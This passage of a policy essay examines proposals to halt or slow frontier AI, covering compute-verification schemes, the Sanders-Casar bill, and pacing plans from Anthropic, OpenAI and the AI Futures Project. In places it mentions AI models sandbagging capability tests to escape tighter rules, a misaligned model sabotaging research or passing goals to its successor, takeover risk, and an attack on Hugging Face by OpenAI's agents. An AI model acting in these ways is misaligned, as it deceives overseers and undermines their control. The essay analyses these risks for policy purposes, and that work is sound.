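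Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that an ideal rule might let a system go ahead only after an international body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use a training compute threshold as a second-best choice because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments.

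### The draft agreement of November 2025

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted, and people could keep using existing models.

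These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training a new model on that scale would be illegal. The drafters chose cautious limits because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting the limits too high could be disastrous. The parties could change them during negotiations or later.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, above which a run would need approval, and about two years to reach 10^24, above which it would be forbidden. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore carry out runs that require approval without being noticed, but would struggle to carry out a forbidden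 one.

To find the chips companies already own, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tip-offs and inspections of suspicious sites. Officials would track new chips from the factory onward. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, so they could tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the visits.

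The treaty would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. To enforce this ban, inspectors would rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers, because researchers can come up with a better training method without using much electricity.

An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. The drafters want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly. That makes sense while its two members agree, but a serious dispute between them could leave it unable to act.

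The drafters want nearly every country to join eventually. They estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone, and that a deal with China that nobody enforced elsewhere would last a couple of years before another country caught up. If a government broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition could cut off its supply of chips and impose sanctions and visa bans. If those measures failed, the coalition would disrupt the country's AI project.

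Scher and his colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this soon, so they propose building up to it in stages. This would let countries find out whether they can count each other's chips before giving up any training. But the early stages could take years, and Scher and his colleagues warn that hardware will spread and AI will improve in the meantime.

### Why the limits would have to tighten

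At the usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks to a third annually. If the gain is a-fold a year, the time until a single chip can do what 16 could do when the treaty began is

T = ln(16) / ln(a)

This takes only 2.5 years with a threefold annual gain, just over five years with a 1.7-fold gain, and about 15 years with a 1.2-fold gain. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^22 operations, which needs no permission, produces a model as good as one that took 10^24 operations at the start after a little over four years.

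A halt lasting decades would therefore have to greatly slow research on algorithms or extend inspections to individual machines. The threefold figure is probably too pessimistic for small clusters, but even at half that pace, a limit written for 2026 would need rewriting several times within a decade.

The draft is outdated in another way. It was meant to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, which some forecasters in 2025 expected between 2028 and 2033. By mid-2026, AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. If a treaty allowed today's models to stay in use, everyone would still have assistants that could do some of the research it forbids, so it would probably now have to restrict some uses of existing models too.

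### How inspectors would check

Scher and Lisa Thiergart assume the cheater is a well-funded, skilled government. They would mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several small sites can train one model together. Even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

| Method | What it could show | State of development in late 2024 | Main difficulty |
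|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Ready | Governments must let inspectors in |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Needs more secure chips | A stolen digital key could fake the location |
| Re-running part of a declared job | The owner's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Very hard to build |
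| Measuring power use | What kind of work chips are doing | Uncertain | A determined state could probably mislead it |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | The groups can't train a model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Training methods that need less communication |
| A secure processor beside each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared job | One version possible in under two years | Tampering |
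| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Long precedent | People must feel safe enough to talk |

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can audit how the computing time is used. The owner keeps a record of every job, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. They then work out whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for an illegal training run.

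A lower threshold leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but it requires a much more accurate audit. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors account for 99% of the chips' time over 90 days. The other 1% could supply 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is too little to break a limit of 10^25 but almost eight times what the draft treaty allows. If inspectors accounted for 99.9%, the remaining time would still be enough for a run the treaty forbids after about four months.

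Scher and Thiergart consider the network limits especially promising. When separate groups of chips train one model, they have to keep exchanging updates for every adjustable value in it. With a trillion values at two bytes each, a full exchange takes about two terabytes, while a long written answer takes a few kilobytes. So a data centre with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups could serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model. An inspector could check the equipment without seeing anyone's code.

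Their example uses groups of 128 chips. That would work against today's largest training runs, but a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three months without exchanging any data with other groups. To keep a full year of work within the draft treaty's limit, each group could have only about 30 chips, and large models run less efficiently when they don't fit in one group.

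Checking capabilities is harder than checking compute. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, without either side stealing the model or the test questions. Secure areas on existing chips can do a basic version of this, although they might not withstand an attack by a state. Even a perfect procedure would give unreliable results if the tests measured capabilities poorly.

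*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they allowed enough physical access. But the vast majority of the methods need years of research first, and proving that known chips aren't doing a large training run "appears difficult". Inspections only need to be good enough that cheating is not worth the risk. Governments that might ever want an agreement have a strong reason to fund this research now, because it doesn't commit them to anything and lost time would be hard to make up.

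### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a definition, a compute limit and a list of dangerous traits. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators have a bill with the same aim.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The first summary, described in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, defined it as AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Existing models arguably met that definition. Under the definition in the September 23 press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance "across most domains" or be able to destroy or disempower humanity, including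 by overthrowing the federal government.

The second version is better, but a court would still have to count domains and decide, for example, whether translating French and translating Welsh are one domain or two. It would also need to know whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

The list of "precursor" traits would matter much sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the ability to hack into computers and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six traits, and using it only inside a company would count as deploying it.

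Del Schlangen, who criticizes the bill in Reason, points out that its sponsors say today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If so, the bill would outlaw models already in use. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both may be right, since a simple customer-service model might have none of the traits. But the leading models seem to have several, and the outcome would depend on how much ability a court required. A supporter who thinks those models are already too dangerous may welcome the strict reading, but she can't also assure their users that nothing will change.

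Congress has banned products by their features before. The 1994 assault weapons law banned guns both by name and by features such as flash suppressors, and manufacturers soon sold similar guns without the listed features. The ability to deceive would be harder to remove from an AI system than a flash suppressor is from a gun, so the AI bill is more likely to cover too much than too little. The new regulator could help by using tests to set a minimum level for each trait.

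The ban on possession could also cover safety researchers, whom the sponsors presumably don't want to stop. These researchers download models to study how they deceive people, and some train deceptive models to test their detection methods. Without a clear exemption, both would be illegal on a literal reading.

The bill's temporary pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules in place. Companies would then submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department could order a system modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled. A president who was slow to staff the department could therefore prolong the pause, and one who disliked the law could end the pause by having the department adopt weak rules.

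People who break the law, whether on purpose or recklessly, could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could forfeit its assets or be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so if engineers can't tell in advance whether a training run will produce a forbidden trait, the safest course is to stay well within the legal limit. That would slow AI considerably, perhaps more than the law's wording suggests.

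Schlangen also notes that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Casar as saying that the bill targets it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement in the new Congress, and thinks it might attract some Republicans. That narrower bill would need a definition even more, because AI already writes most of the code at the major companies and a ban on any AI contribution would shut those companies down.

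The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause wouldn't wait for either. Casar raised the objection that a mandatory pause should wait for an agreement, and replied that no other industry sets safety rules according to its own appetite for risk. His reply is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it isn't an answer to the question about China.

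Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted something more measured. The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would hold back medicine and productivity. The bill was still in committee in November. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could repair the wording then.

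### Surveillance, countries that refuse and research freedom

Inspectors who can see what every large cluster is doing might learn trade secrets, military plans or what citizens ask their chatbots. Scher and his colleagues admit that the draft agreement could leak sensitive information and gives authoritarian governments some opportunities, though they think the present course gives them more. However, the 16-chip rule does not cover home computers. Some of the technical methods would also reveal less than a visit, because a network limit needs no access to code and a location check only has to show roughly where a chip is.

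This reply is convincing for a treaty that lasts a few years. If efficiency triples every year, the value of the equipment worth monitoring falls from $500,000 to about $19,000 after three years, less than the price of one H100. By then inspectors would have reason to monitor individuals as well as companies. The parties would have to either accept that much surveillance or leave small clusters unmonitored and hope that the research ban had held.

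Conflict with countries that stay out is a more serious worry. The drafters expect nearly every state to join a coalition led by the two strongest powers, especially if members get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. That seems right for a small country that depends on imported chips. Sanctions would also have some time to work, since the next most advanced country may be a couple of years behind.

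A nuclear-armed state that refused would be much harder to deal with. To "disrupt" its AI project, the coalition might have to use sabotage or even a military strike, and it would be acting on intelligence that could be wrong. The drafters answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is intolerable, so a dangerous enforcement policy may still be safer than none. Someone who puts that chance at 1% could reasonably prefer to leave that state alone and rely on export controls.

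The drafters say the restrictions on research would be narrow but might have to expand. Most university research would fit below 10^22 operations. But safety and capability research are hard to separate, so officials unsure how to classify a project might delay the alignment research that the halt is supposed to make time for.

Governments can't easily satisfy critics of surveillance and critics of research limits at once. If researchers can freely publish better training methods, inspectors have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Leaving small clusters alone for decades would therefore require governments to limit research on training methods. A shorter halt needs less surveillance and fewer limits on research.

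## Slowing development without stopping it

Most of the pacing proposals from 2026 would let a few American companies keep building stronger models, but more slowly. Inspectors could work inside those companies, so nobody would need to search the world for hidden chips. The drawback is that a slowdown in one country can last only until its rivals catch up.

### Limits on how companies use their chips

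In August 2026, a week after employees of frontier AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI research, the AI Futures Project published four measures that the US government could impose on American companies. The group had spent less than a week on them and calls them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary stop. Companies would use their computing power only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle, so auditors would have only one number to check. Frontier training would stop while the rule lasted, but companies could still stockpile training data and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The group sees this as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far off.

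A longer-lasting rule would require a company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research often improves capabilities too, so the group counts the 25% as another 5% of capability research in its modelling, for an effective total of 10%.

The cut would be large at first but would shrink as companies added chips. For a company that now uses half its chips to develop new models, the rule would reduce research computing by four-fifths. If the company's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, its research computing would return to the original level after about 21 months. The government would therefore have to keep adjusting the shares, and the group wants it to base those adjustments on regular tests of the companies' best internal models.

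In the group's simulations, most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak. The group considers this a serious defect, because extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and models can help with safety research.

A company could cheat by having a customer generate training data on its models and then buying the data back, or by training on records of what customers do. The group would forbid both and enforce the bans through whistleblowers, harsh penalties and auditors with wide access. A company might also train its models to do badly on tests of AI research ability, so that the government would see no reason to tighten the shares. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the models a little more on such tasks, which should bring back a hidden ability.

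The publication requirement means that officials would mostly not have to tell safety research from capability research, which they would struggle to do. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would pay for all of the work and then have to give the results to its competitors. The group worries that companies would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models. The group would start with a share of 5%, small enough not to matter if companies wasted all of it, and allow some redactions. The share would rise to 25% only if the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

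### Making researchers use older models

The group next suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would replace the 70% share for customers, although the government could keep the safety share. Auditors would check each model's age, which is easy, but they would also have the harder job of deciding whether a given piece of work counts as AI research.

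Compared with minimum shares, this rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, when models contribute more to research. If a company's models improve 1.9 times as fast as they used to, as METR found at Anthropic, a nine-month-old model is behind by what used to be about 17 months of progress. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly speed up its own development can also accept the rule fairly easily, because they would expect researchers to lose little by using an older assistant.

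The rule has two other attractions. The public would usually get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, so society would have some time to react. The rule would also delay any chance for a misaligned model to sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could then describe capability research as one of these. If that happened too often, the group would drop the exemptions, and safety researchers would have to work with old models as well. A company could also keep updating an old model and insist that it was still the same one. The group thinks auditors could learn to classify the work with practice, but admits that it hasn't studied this option as deeply as the others.

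### A cap on risk

The pace of progress is only a proxy for danger, so the group would ideally limit danger itself. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit. A company could then speed up by becoming safer. For example, it would benefit from switching to a training method that was ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. Under a limit on chips, it would have no reason to switch.

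The group illustrates this with its 18-month sprint from automated coding to AI that beats top human experts. At full speed, the assessors put the chance of a takeover at 75%. With the cap, the United States might reduce it to around 40% while staying ahead of China, which the group says would mean an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. After n months, the combined risk is

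R(n) = 1 − 0.99^(3n)

which reaches 40% when n is 17. So the sum is right if the dangerous period lasts about 17 months. But it would last 18 months at full speed, and the purpose of pacing is to make it longer. If the cap stretched it to 30 months, three companies at 1% a month would reach 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6%. The number of companies matters just as much, since five of them at 1% would reach 57% in 17 months. A government that cares about the total would have to set a limit for the whole industry over the whole period and then divide it up.

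The group still sees 1% as an improvement because its example implies about 2.5% a month for each company at full speed. It also concedes that the limit is enormous. The American aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. A limit of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The group accepts the limit only because it doubts that the United States can reduce the risk much further alone without being overtaken.

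People who think China would agree to a mutual halt have no reason to accept those odds, and many others would say that no government is entitled to license a 40% chance of humanity permanently losing control. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5% might object instead that the assessors could be wrong. On her estimate, each company creates about a 0.1% risk a month, so a cap based on accurate estimates would never slow anyone down. But the assessors would have no past AI takeovers to check their estimates against, and the METR risk report that the group cites as a forerunner contains no numerical estimates.

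Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could also use assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgment was biased. A minimum share leaves less room for this because a company either meets it or doesn't. The group acknowledges both problems and adds that monthly limits would do little to encourage long-term alignment research and might not cover the danger that a competitor steals a model.

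The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can fully automate coding, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030, going by their median forecasts. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing would help today, but all of them want trials to start immediately, partly because a government that plans to wait for the right moment may change its mind or recognize that moment too late.

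### Amodei's plan and his five principles

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

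The evaluators make it possible to check the other promises. They work alongside company staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks. An ordinary safety test covers a finished model, but an embedded evaluator can also examine how the company trains its models, whether it follows its own rules, and any recent problems. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted companies to begin voluntarily because laws take time. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

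Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says neither company has given evaluators the full access that employees have, because even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who find a problem also need someone with the power to act on it.

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, is about that power. It outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mynavi News (2026) describe the five parts as follows.

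- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or a licensed outsider would test the models. If the risk to society was unacceptable, the authorities could block a release, and could also stop training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
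- A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help to improve later models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain levels of capability if its safety and security had not improved to match.

All five apply to what a company does before release. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) instead argues for stricter testing before a model goes on general sale, as with new medicines, and no slowdown in development. This would protect customers without slowing research. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried that out during development, and it would not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. Testing before sale also suits medicines better, because a dangerous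 drug stays in the laboratory until somebody takes it out, and nobody can guarantee that a capable AI agent will.

The last of Amodei's elements is close to a conditional pause. If a company's models reach a threshold before its safeguards are ready, it has to stop until they are, which may take a long time if nobody knows how to build them. Amodei says he opposes pausing, but a legislator could write this fifth element strictly enough to pause every frontier company, or loosely enough to change nothing.

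### What a waiting period would slow

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei describing two extremes. At one extreme, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. With a waiting period, lawmakers don't have to list every kind of help in between, but somebody still has to decide which research is aimed at capabilities.

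Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it during that time. Anthropic calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

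How much a wait slows development depends on how fast companies would otherwise go. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each model did all the work of building the next one and no work happened during the wait.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
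| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

At today's speed, when a model takes six months to build, a two-week wait makes almost no difference. If AI systems could build one in a week, the same wait would cut the rate of new models by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait would cut it by more than nine-tenths. A fixed wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The table exaggerates the effect, however, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

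A wait also doesn't limit the size of each step. It gives people up to three months to study a new model before the model starts changing its successors. That may not be enough, since METR was unsure about Anthropic's early warning threshold for longer. The agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than whether the initial wait is 60 or 90 days.

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, calculates that the trial's 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop and no progress happens during the waits. He considers even that generous, since there may be fewer than six generations left. By the same calculation, the wait Amodei wants in law would gain 12 to 18 months in total, and a nine-month wait between generations would gain four and a half years.

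Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. Amodei's reason is that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 60-day wait could use up most of a lead. This fairly explains why a law is needed. But it also means we can learn very little from Anthropic's trial, beyond how the company would run a waiting period, about whether it would accept one that weakened its competitive position.

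### OpenAI's limits and how it would measure them

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's proposal. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

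Amodei wants limits so that safety work can catch up, after which development could presumably speed up again. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman say instead that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. On that view, society would still need a limit after solving alignment, and would have to decide how far ahead of people AI should get.

Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. The usual form is the logarithm,

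L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

where n is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard, e^(−L) is the probability that the model typically gives to the right token. OpenAI's figures come mainly from the company's own code.

| Model or stage | L | Typical probability of the right token |
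|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to let L fall below some value until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models than reading their written reasoning. Unlike a limit on computing power, this accounts for more efficient training methods, which lower L even if the number of operations stays the same. A developer can also track L during training and stop near the limit, instead of finding out afterwards what the model can do.

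But the table also shows why the limit is hard to choose. Between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics, the typical probability rose by only seven percentage points. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what will appear next.

A larger problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Having a model reason at length makes it much more capable without changing its score. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between, including its reasoning models. Scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now, but companies that reached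 a limit on pretraining would have a strong incentive to focus on later training.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company breaks text into tokens differently and tests on different data. Microsoft made a comparison possible by using OpenAI's test data and the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. It suggested measuring the loss per byte of text instead, which would remove the difference in tokens. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't check scores on OpenAI's private code. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity also compares models only with one another, which is awkward for limits that are supposed to be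 relative to people.

The proposal has no initial limit, no verifier and no penalty. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI would leave the standards to agreement among companies, while Amodei would give the decisions to public authorities. OpenAI says it paused some of its training in September without knowing whether its rivals were working to comparable standards. Publishing scores would help companies judge this, even if nobody agrees on a limit.

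### Too weak to prevent disaster

Supporters of a ban think both companies are asking for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If superintelligence can't be made safe in time, slowing down would only delay the disaster. This objection applies more to waiting periods and minimum shares, which let progress continue whatever the evidence shows, than to thresholds that a company can't pass without adequate safeguards.

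Mowshowitz supports Amodei's calls for risk assessments and testing, but doubts that either would constrain companies much. The major companies already test their models and write risk reports, so a law requiring both might change little unless someone can reject a bad report. He expects that a company could satisfy such a law without becoming safer if it wanted to. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with California's AI law and kept another as its real policy.

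Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. Amodei gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. A mutual pause with good inspections would largely deal with the first. The other two would remain, but Amodei's critics dispute that AI can be built safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes it.

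### Too kind to large companies, or too harsh on American ones

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects established companies to use their large legal teams to write the rules and shut out newcomers. The first objection is serious, because an agency that can block training could favour its friends. The AI Futures Project has a similar fear about its risk assessors. The second is less convincing when a law applies only near the frontier, where a start-up with an ordinary budget can't compete anyway. It would become more convincing if the law's threshold stayed fixed while training got cheaper.

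Critics on the left have a related worry that a weak federal law could block stronger state laws and make the industry look responsible. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) gave this warning in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, after Amodei called for federal transparency rules that year. They cited Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology. Amodei's new outline partly addresses this worry, since states could go further in most areas and a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Those clauses might not survive negotiations in Congress, so support for the outline should not be treated as support for whatever bill emerges.

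Trump objects that strict rules would let China catch up. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls and protections against copying, and to cut off China's remote access to data centres. These measures would make it harder to carry out his third step, which includes coordination with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

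In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a personal essay, an OpenAI employee would support laws that keep people in control of AI development, but fears that alarm about self-improvement will lead to rules against using AI to improve AI at all, which companies have done for years. Such rules could hold back economic growth, medicine and national security. Some of this criticism applies to Amodei's waiting period, which would cover closely supervised research as well as unsupervised research. But it would delay only the use of the newest model, and researchers could keep using the previous one.

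### What the companies stand to gain

A company that is ahead has reason to want its competitors to slow down. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* raises the suspicion that this motivates Anthropic, but judges its leaders sincere because they have worried about losing control of AI for years. Anthropic also went public in November 2026, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. According to Mowshowitz, its share prospectus states that the call to pace the frontier does not describe Anthropic's own development or release timelines. That may be legal caution, and Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but the company was giving investors a different message from the one it gave the public.

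OpenAI stands to benefit from a measure that it has spent years optimising and from standards that companies set for themselves, though publishing its scores helped its competitors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay in three words after xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the essay, and Google has released four frontier models since mid-October.

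Motives are hard to establish, but it is easier to work out whom each rule would hurt. A waiting period would most hurt companies whose new models do much of their research. These include Anthropic, so Amodei is asking for a rule that would also bind his own company. A common limit on perplexity would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up, which suits Microsoft better than OpenAI. Requiring companies to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers would favour those with plenty of customers. A company with huge data centres and few users would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle.

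These rules will be hard to pass while Trump opposes them. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They could overcome a filibuster with four Republican senators, but overriding a veto would take 11, along with up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft before training more powerful ones. That requirement would delay the more powerful models by a year if securing the existing ones against a foreign government took that long, though few members of Congress would call it a slowdown.

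## What happened when research and AI were restricted

Critics of bans and milder limits often point to side effects. They expect people to find ways around any law, with results that may be worse than what the law stopped. Nora Belrose's list from the 2023 debate includes four such predictions that past cases can test: researchers would move abroad, laboratories would secretly evade the rules, companies would exploit loopholes in the definitions, and the question of when to end the pause would become a political fight. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause, because the versions most likely to be adopted would set safety back badly.

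Past restrictions on research and AI offer some evidence about how a realistic pause might work, but none closely resembles a multi-year halt to frontier training. The AI restrictions lasted days or weeks, and the longer halts were on biology experiments.

### Who gains power when governments restrict AI

Some opponents also predict that restrictions would concentrate power. Quintin Pope, who took part in the same debate as Belrose, argued that AI tends to centralise power anyway and that policymakers should not make this worse. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and a licensing system would add the cost of lawyers and lobbyists. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* compares Senator Sanders's proposal to India's License Raj, a system of business permits that large firms learned to use to their advantage. But the article accepts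 guardrails for the largest frontier models, so it opposes a general pause rather than all restrictions.

Some smaller AI companies think a freeze would help the largest ones. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models says that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. He estimates that his institute is six months behind the leaders. Alvaro Bedoya, a former federal trade commissioner, expects that smaller firms would have to sell to a leader or close.

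Whether a freeze would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind depends on which training it stops. If everyone has to stop training, the gap stays the same. If the rule forbids only models stronger than today's best, the institute can keep training until it catches up, and the leaders lose their technical advantage, though not their customers. The 2023 open letter was of the second kind, since it would have stopped only systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Sanders and Casar bill is closer to the first, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is far below the largest training runs and would also cover many developers behind the leaders.

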